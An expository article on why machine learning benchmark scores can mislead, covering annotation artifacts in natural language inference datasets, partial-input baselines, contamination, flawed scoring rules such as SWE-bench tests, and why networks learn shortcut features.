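# Why benchmark datasets stop predicting real-world performance: annotation artifacts, shortcut learning and controlled data collection

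## What does a benchmark score claim about the world?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with reference answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The examples in MNIST are small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and a model earns a point for each digit it names correctly. ImageNet works the same way with photographs in 1,000 classes. MMLU has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

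Researchers use benchmark scores to decide which methods deserve more work. Chief executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders, as Moritz Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, and buyers use scores to predict how well a model will do their own work. Those predictions are often too high. A frequent cause is that the way people gathered, wrote or labelled the examples linked the correct answers to features unrelated to the task. A model that learns those features scores well on the benchmark but fails where the link no longer holds.

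Benchmarks began with the narrower purpose of showing a funder whether a team had made progress on one concrete problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern form to the late 1980s and to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had funded research that made grand promises about translation and object recognition but produced little. It then turned to concrete problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for judging them.

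### Fitting a model and testing it

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one class from a fixed list. To build one, researchers collect examples and label each with the answer that counts as correct. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to fit the labelled examples.

The method goes back to the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how it worked. The machine read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, multiplied each pixel value by a coefficient and added up the products. A positive sum meant class 1, and anything else meant class −1. Whenever the machine got an image wrong, it corrected the coefficients a little. If any rule of this form could separate the two classes, the machine would make only a limited number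 of mistakes before it got every image right. A modern neural network has many layers of such sums and often billions of coefficients, but it is trained in a similar way. The training procedure measures how wrong the outputs are on some labelled examples, shifts each coefficient slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The correction depends only on the inputs and the labels, so the network can come to rely on any feature that lowers the error, whether or not a person would think it relevant.

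A large network can also lower its error by memorising the examples, which does not help with new ones. Researchers therefore split the examples at random before training. The network learns from the training set and is scored on the test set, which it was not trained on. Because the split is random, both sets follow the same distribution, so any given kind of input, with its label, is equally likely to appear in either. This makes the test a same-distribution test, also called an "i.i.d." test (for independent and identically distributed). In a shifted test, or out-of-distribution test, the examples come from a different process, such as collection at another hospital or by other photographers.

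### From the test set to the distribution

Write S for the test set and |S| for the number of items in it. The test error is

L_S = (1/|S|) × (number of wrong answers on S).

A model that gets 800 items out of 10,000 wrong has a test error, L_S, of 0.08, or an accuracy of 92%. The expected error, L_D, is the probability that the model answers wrongly on one new example from the distribution D behind the dataset. Measuring L_D directly would take an unlimited supply of examples, so researchers assume that L_S is a good stand-in for it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) write in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that this assumption "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

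The assumption is sound when the test set is a fresh random draw. If the model is final before the items are drawn, it gets each item wrong with probability L_D, independently of the others, so the expected share of wrong answers is exactly L_D. The standard deviation of that share is √(L_D(1 − L_D)/|S|), which is largest for a model that is wrong half the time. With 10,000 items, that maximum is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. About 95% of draws fall within two standard deviations, which agrees with the 95% confidence interval of at most ±1 percentage point that Recht and colleagues give for 10,000 items. Even at 99.99% confidence, the interval is at most ±2 points. For a benchmark of 500 items, the 95% interval can be as wide as ±4.4 points.

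According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this inference requires test items that are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and sufficient in number. Many benchmarks do not obviously meet these conditions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a benchmark's makers picked its items by hand, it is hard to say which population a confidence interval would refer to.

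*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two readings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because they also account for the choice of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

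### From the distribution to use

A buyer cares about a further quantity. Call it L_U, the error in the situations in which the model will actually work. It breaks down as

L_U = L_S + (L_D − L_S) + (L_U − L_D).

Statistical methods can bound L_D − L_S, and the bound tightens as the test set grows. They give no such bound on L_U − L_D, which does not depend on the size of the test set. People who quote a score as a forecast usually implicitly assume that L_U − L_D is zero.

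The gap between benchmark and real-world performance can be large. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

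Suppose, for illustration, that hospitals A and B contribute equally many scans, and that 90% of the scans from A and 10% of those from B show pneumonia. A rule that answers "pneumonia" for A and "healthy" for B, without looking at the lungs, is right 90% of the time. It will also score about 90% on any random test split, with a margin of error of about ±0.6 points for 10,000 scans. Scans from hospital C have no token for the rule to read, so if half the patients there have pneumonia, it does no better than chance.

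Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured performance M of a set of models F supports a wider inference I only together with additional assumptions A, which need evidence of their own. Psychologists have long studied this problem as construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the tester wants to know. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, shows why such evidence matters. In some cases, model rankings agreed more closely between benchmarks with a similar format than between benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept.

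Benchmarks have still driven much progress because, Hardt argues, model rankings tend to carry over from one dataset to another even when accuracies do not. A researcher comparing two methods does not need to know L_U − L_D if it is roughly equal for both, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model does need to know it. Hardt also warns that rankings were stable in the era of image classifiers, and that this stability does not extend to the many-task benchmarks now common for language models.

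### Confounds and controls

Experimental psychologists met the same problem with animals. In a story that Geirhos and colleagues tell, rats learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of the walls. This was odd, because the rat retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the remarkable colour vision disappeared. (The story reached one of the authors by personal communication in the early 1990s, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

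The smell was a confound, a feature of the input that correlates with the correct answer in the data but does not define it. A control is a step in data collection that fixes or randomises a possible confound so that it cannot predict the answer. For example, the experimenters could have given every wall the same scent or shuffled the scents among the colours. Running more rats through the original maze would not have helped, because every extra trial would have paired the same colour with the same smell and made the experimenters more confident in a false conclusion.

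In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) observe that machine learning relies "almost exclusively on dataset size" to reduce confounds, whereas other sciences build controls into their data. Careful controls are hard to apply to millions of examples, and researchers hope that a big enough collection will include odd cases along with typical ones, so that no clue stays reliable. Barbu and colleagues think size is not enough, because rare cases remain rare and the sources are biased. To try controls instead, they built a test set of household objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

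### Four ways for a score to mislead

A benchmark score can mislead because of confounding clues in the data, an unrepresentative source, contamination, or a scoring rule that differs from what users need. These problems often occur together, but fixing one may not help with the others.

Clues in the data, such as the hospital token, let a model find the answer without doing the task. Other clues are annotation artifacts, patterns that the people who write or label the examples leave behind. Geirhos and colleagues mention a dataset of arguments in which the language model BERT could beat chance at finding the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not". A new random draw from the same dataset contains the same clues, so L_S and L_D are both low, and both are poor guides to L_U.

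An unrepresentative source can make a benchmark score misleading even when nothing in the data gives the answer away. Many image datasets come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Barbu and colleagues point out that people upload pictures they want others to see, which leaves out many backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model might solve AIME problems by sound reasoning and still fail on the same problems with larger numbers.

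Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It undermines the step from L_S to L_D because the model is no longer independent of the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as well as exact copies, and lists several routes: benchmark files scraped from the web, blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems, question-and-answer sets for later training, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training on another random split of the same benchmark. By that definition, practically every ImageNet classifier is contaminated, since models were normally trained on the benchmark's own training set. The broader definition makes more sense for language models, because developers present them as general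 and people read their scores as measures of general ability.

It is hard to tell from the outside how much contamination raises a score, because leaked items may also be easier or better known. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by leaking items on purpose. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, in which the correct answer depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. He trained two versions of each of two language models, each version on the private facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task could be compared between a version trained on its private fact and one that was not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by nearly as much when Singh reworded the tasks, so removing exact copies from training data would not remove the effect. The size of these gains can't be assumed to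 hold for ordinary benchmarks, because Singh repeated each leaked fact 32 times in training and unexposed models could only guess, whereas models can solve many ordinary test items unaided.

The last problem is the scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a change to the code, and automated tests decide whether it passes. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of such projects review changes written by AI systems from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. The systems had one attempt and none of the feedback a human contributor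 would normally get, so METR does not take the gap as proof of a limit on what they can do.

A scoring rule can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an OpenAI model often failed them. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems, which even a perfect programmer might therefore fail. Some models still passed such problems. One hidden test required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly call for. Contamination let GPT-5.2 supply it anyway; its written reasoning mentioned that the software had gained such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from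 noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, including some whose tests were so loose that incomplete solutions could pass.

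## How do the people who write the data leave clues to the answer?

The best-documented annotation artifacts come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and then a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is entailment if the truth of the premise guarantees the truth of the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers adopted the task as a test of language understanding because the label describes a relation between the meanings of the two sentences. Someone who has read only the hypothesis should therefore have little basis for choosing the label.

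### Sentences written to order

Before 2015, the main hand-labelled collections for this task held fewer than a thousand pairs each, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. To build it, the researchers paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", for which a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

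Every premise gets one hypothesis for each label, so the labels are balanced and a model that always gives the same answer is right about a third of the time. Bowman and colleagues also had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs. In 98% of these, at least three of the five labels agreed. This check catches wrong labels but not clues, because a correct label can still be obvious from the hypothesis alone.

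In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) applied nearly the same procedure to ten genres of English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls, to build MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training set. The "matched" test uses those five, and the "mismatched" test uses the other five.

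When people have to invent sentences quickly, they fall back on habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out the people's sexes and turns an exact number into a minimum. The neutral hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a motive. The contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", contains a "not".

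Workers used the same strategies throughout the dataset. For entailed hypotheses, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", because a general statement follows from a more specific one. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", or a reason introduced by "because", which add plausible details that the caption leaves open. To contradict a caption, workers wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that the people in the photo were sleeping, which is incompatible with almost any activity. Many of the photos show dogs, which is probably why "cat" is a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits, because the sample answers about the two dogs already contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

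Length is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, put numbers on single words. For a word w and a label l they computed

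p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label. A word that carried no information would score about 0.33 for each of the three labels. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times and scored 1.00 for contradiction. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 (108 occurrences) and "cat" 0.84 (49). "Tall" scored 0.93 for neutral, and "instrument" 0.90 for entailment. Even the most telling words are fairly rare, so a model needs many such clues to get far.

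Williams and colleagues noticed a milder version of the negation habit in their own data. In the MultiNLI development set, 48% of the pairs with a negation were contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that negation words are not associated with contradiction in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

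### Answering without the premise

To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as a collection of words and two-word sequences. A model given only part of the question is called a partial-input baseline, and its score shows how much one can answer from that part. The classifier was right on 67.0% of the SNLI test set, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI it was right on 53.9% of the matched test and 52.3% of the mismatched one, against 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. A classifier in *HypoNLI* (2020) that used only single words still reached 60.2% on SNLI.

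The classifier scored less than two points lower on MultiNLI's mismatched test than on its matched test, even though the mismatched test contains genres absent from the training data and so differs in subject and style. Workers had done the same job in every genre and left much the same clues. Testing on shifted data exposes a shortcut only if the shift changes the confound that the shortcut depends on.

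A high partial-input score proves that clues exist, but not that models which read both sentences use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into an "easy" part, which fastText had answered correctly without the premise, and a "hard" part, which it had got wrong. They then tested three of the best models of the time. On SNLI, the models scored 84.7% to 86.5% overall, 92.4% to 93.4% on the easy part and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, they scored 72.0% to 77.0% overall and 55.8% to 64.1% on the hard part.

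Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The drop in accuracy on the hard part supports this, but the effect of artifacts is probably smaller than the drop suggests. A pair may be in the hard part for other reasons, such as a doubtful label or an unusual inference. The models also clearly did more than fastText, which by construction scores zero on the hard part.

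Poliak and colleagues ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets. The table lists them by size.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Pairs (thousands) | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Pronouns replaced in existing sentences | 3.4 | 49.95% | 49.95% |
| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 5 | 85.27% | 85.27% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 10 | 56.87% | 56.87% |
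| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 10 | 42.40% | 42.40% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 25 | 60.04% | 66.56% |
| JOCI | Software | 30 | 57.26% | 62.61% |
| SPR | Templates | 150 | 65.44% | 86.57% |
| FN+ | Automatic word replacement | 150 | 57.48% | 61.11% |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | Workers | 433 | 35.45% | 55.52% |
| SNLI | Workers | 570 | 34.28% | 69.00% |

The largest relative gains are on the two datasets that workers wrote, but clues also arise without a human writer. In FN+, software replaced words with supposed paraphrases. Bad replacements produced sentences such as "That is the road the system works", so broken grammar became a sign of "not entailed". In samples of hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed.

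The clues in SPR are less objectionable. Its hypotheses ascribe properties to things in the premise, and the model could often judge them from general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Without reading a premise, it beat the best published result on the dataset, which was 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues do not call this strictly wrong, because background knowledge is part of understanding language. But an item that a model can answer from such knowledge is a weak test of whether it can reason from a premise.

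On DPR, ADD-1, SICK and MPE, the model gave every item the most common label, so it gained nothing. When a partial-input baseline fails, it shows only that one model, trained on a certain amount of data, found no clues. MPE does look cleaner word by word, with "sitting" scoring 0.51 for contradiction and "woman" 0.55, but these four datasets are also the smallest of the ten, and a network may need more than 10,000 pairs to pick up a faint clue. For SICK, Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which features such as the presence of negation predicted the labels well.

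### Should any single word predict the label?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because meaning comes from the way words combine. This includes correlations that look like facts about language rather than accidents of data collection. "Amazing" can follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which p(y | xᵢ), the probability of label y given one simple feature xᵢ such as the presence of a word, is the same for every label.

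People who write data for such a task will bend it, and Gardner and colleagues model this as a habit of discarding examples. Take a task with two labels, positive and negative, and suppose that without bias "amazing" would occur equally often under both. The writer keeps every positive example with the word but discards a negative one with probability r and tries again. For each positive example that survives, 1 − r negative ones survive on average, so the positive share among examples with "amazing" is

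1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 the share is one half, and with r = 0.5 it is two thirds. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting ten times as many examples from the same writers would make the estimate of two thirds more precise but would not move it towards one half. Gardner and colleagues offer this as an approximation of the result, not as a theory of how writers think. Hiring more writers helps if their biases differ and cancel out, but a bias they all picked up from the same instructions will remain.

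The model leads to a simple test. For a word with n occurrences, let p̂ be the share that come with a given label, and let p₀ be the share one would expect if the word carried no information. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

is the number of standard deviations between the observed share and the expected one. Suppose, as an invented case, that a word occurs in 400 hypotheses, that 60% of these are contradictions and that there are three balanced labels. The expected share is 1/3, and the standard deviation is √((1/3 × 2/3)/400) ≈ 0.0236, so z = (0.600 − 0.333)/0.0236 ≈ 11.3. In absolute numbers, the dataset has 240 contradictions with the word where chance would give about 133.

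SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so some will seem linked to a label by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The invented word passes easily. If it occurred only 40 times, with the same 60% share, its z would be about 3.6 and it would not pass. A word that occurs 40,000 times would pass with a share of only 34.5%. A high z therefore means that a link is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is strong. The words with the highest z in SNLI include "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there", which is associated with entailment.

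Gardner and colleagues tested whether such weak links affect a model by feeding single words to one trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that these inputs were very unnatural, and a word may have less influence inside a full sentence.

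Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this definition of a spurious correlation is too broad. If reviewers like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers for whom "amazing" is a negative word. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also usually leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it.

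Eisenstein then uses a small artificial grammar of food reviews to work out what it would take for no word to predict the label. Reviewers would have to praise each food equally often and negate exactly half of their sentences, whatever their opinion, so half of the favourable reviews would say something like "wasn't disappointing". Real text will almost never meet these conditions, so words correlate with labels even if no annotator is biased. The words would still matter if the conditions were met, because a "not" reverses the meaning of every sentence even in the perfectly balanced grammar. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise separates words that have no bearing on the label from words that help to determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

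The two sides partly differ over what a dataset is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to a program that sorts film reviews, but object to it in a test of linguistic competence. Eisenstein's view seems more useful for judging whether a score will hold up elsewhere, because that depends on which links between words and labels are likely to change. The z-test can produce a list of suspect words, but someone who knows the task has to review it. For example, "sleeping" predicts contradiction in SNLI because of the way workers wrote, while "animal" predicts entailment partly because dogs are animals.

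### Answer options that reveal the key

Many benchmarks for today's language models are multiple-choice tests, and somebody has to write the wrong options. For these tests, the counterpart of a hypothesis-only baseline is a model that sees the options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and tested it on items held out from training.

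| Benchmark | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, and the model saw neither the image nor the question. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce its faults. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to add wrong options to MMLU's questions, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This cut the chance score to 10%, yet the options-only score rose slightly. The options-only score was 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options. Language models evidently have writing habits that another model can learn.

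These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much an ordinary test-taker gets from them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may not use the clues.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may also have inferred the question from the options, rather than used a shortcut. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick, or because the list suggests a question about recycling. To tell the two apart, they asked three leading models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the answer was right and the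 guessed question did not match the real one. This reduced the share of suspect items in the original TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Removing the suspect items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

The correction may go too far, however. A model that had memorised an item could also reproduce its question, and Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. Even when a model does work out the question from the answer options, its score overstates real-world performance, because users ordinarily ask questions without supplying options.

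In law exams, the clue can be expert knowledge. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is to perform "various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code can recognise its wording in the correct option without seeing the question. Ovcharov first removed the questions that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could often guess from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% without seeing the question and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, compared with 25% by chance. Ovcharov found no evidence that the models were recalling the published exam.

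A score above chance does not always mean that a model has read the options. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2% on the same items, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29.0% of them. Ovcharov corrects for such habits by computing

habit = Σⱼ qⱼgⱼ,

where qⱼ is the share of items on which the model picks position j, and gⱼ is the share in which j is correct. For Llama this comes to 28.7%, which leaves an excess of half a point. For GPT-5.6 the habit score is 25.0% and the excess is 26.5 points. Of 18 models that had played no part in the selection, only four had an excess of more than about 3 points.

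The format of the options matters more than the subject. Ovcharov's test performed at chance on LEXam, another law benchmark. LEXam's options have the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, so they mean nothing by themselves.

Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the options. In their method, answer matching, a model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it matches the reference answer. They tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with that program (0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Multiple-choice grading reached 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the tested model could not solve without the options. Switching to answer matching also changed the rankings of several models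 on other benchmarks. The method needs questions specific enough to have one recognisable answer, so some existing items have to be dropped or rewritten, and it does not remove clues in the question itself.

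## Why does a network learn the clue instead of the task?

A clue in the data, such as the negations in SNLI's contradictions, makes a shortcut possible but not inevitable. The same examples usually also contain the information a person would use. Whether the network comes to rely on the clue or on that information depends on how well each predicts the label and how easily the network learns to use it.

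### Rules that pass the same test

Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a model might learn by where they stop working. Their example is a small dataset of white stars and moons. In the training images, every star is in the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right.

| Kind of rule | Example | Training set | Same-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
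| Uninformative | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Memorise each training image | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by the position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Go by the shape | Works | Works | Works |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on these images. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when position no longer depended on shape.

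A test set from the same distribution, however large, would not distinguish the position rule from the shape rule, because the process that produced the images never puts a star in the top left. Both rules give the same answer on every image it produces, so they have the same expected error L_D. Counting white pixels would also work, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

For the same reason, the training data cannot determine which of these rules the network learns, but the design of the network can settle the choice. The network in the example was fully connected, meaning it had separate coefficients for every pixel, so it could easily use position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

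### When the clue predicts better than the task

Most clues are less reliable than the position of the stars. Suppose two labels are equally common and a clue matches the correct one in 95% of the data. The model can also detect the intended feature, but misidentifies it 10% of the time. Using the clue gives 95% accuracy and using the feature gives 90%, so training favours the clue.

A model that can use both the cue and the feature still makes the fewest errors by always following the cue. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the feature reading is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then only the cue is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and only the feature reading is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. When the two disagree, the cue is therefore right about 68% of the time. A model that learns to follow the cue has been trained correctly, because this is the best rule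 for the data.

On data where the cue matches the label only half the time, the cue rule scores 50% and the feature rule still scores 90%, so the ranking reverses. Even a drop in the cue's agreement from 95% to just under 90% would reverse it. If a model could identify the intended feature with less than 5% error, relying on the cue would not have improved its accuracy on the original data, which is one reason to hope that better models take fewer shortcuts.

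*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports a similar experiment. The task was to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even perfect reading of the digits could score only 75%. Each digit was red or green, and the colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. The same kind of network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test.

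### Why training finds the easy feature first

A network can learn a cue even when another feature predicts the label better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. For example, colour separates white swans from most bears with a simple boundary, but fails on polar bears. Shape works for polar bears too, but needs a much more complicated boundary.

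In one of the datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is a simple feature, because a single cut separates the two classes. The other 49 are complex features, each needing four cuts because the classes alternate in five bands. Any one of the numbers is enough for a perfect score. After training networks on these lists, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of a feature among the examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones at once made no difference. A network trained on 249 complex features and one simple one behaved the same way. Networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% with them once the simple feature was removed.

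The result also held for images that stacked a handwritten 0 on a photo of a car, or a 1 on a photo of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature only 95% accurate and left the complex ones, now with seven bands each, at 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. They scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data, so they apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a complex feature that would have classified them all correctly. Searching over learning rates and other settings did not help, though Shah and colleagues do not rule out that other settings could.

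Part of the explanation lies in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With the usual cross-entropy loss for two classes, an example's pull on the model's output is proportional to

1 − p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. An example at p = 0.5 has a pull of 0.5, and one at p = 0.99 has a pull of 0.01, which is fifty times weaker. Suppose the network learns an easy cue early and becomes confident about most of the data. Those examples then hardly affect the coefficients any more, including the ones that would have come to read the intended feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rare ones. Geirhos and colleagues point to a similar effect in animals, which sometimes fail to connect a new signal with food if they already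 know another signal that predicts it.

*Gradient Starvation* proves the effect for a simplified case. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger of two coupled features, and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

Strengthening the first feature makes the network respond less to the second. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters.

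If overconfidence keeps a network from learning other features, a penalty on large outputs should help. The penalty raised the test score on the coloured digits from 23.7% to 68.4%, though the experimenters tuned the method with access to the test data. The network still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes, which now usually determined its answer. The experimenters also tried a version of the penalty on photos of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men, the worst group. The penalty raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% but lowered the average to 91.6%, so a comparison of averages alone would favour ordinary training.

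These experiments show that ordinary training can ignore a good feature, but not how often this happens on real tasks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier work relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their definition covers networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the misleading features in real data are the simple ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

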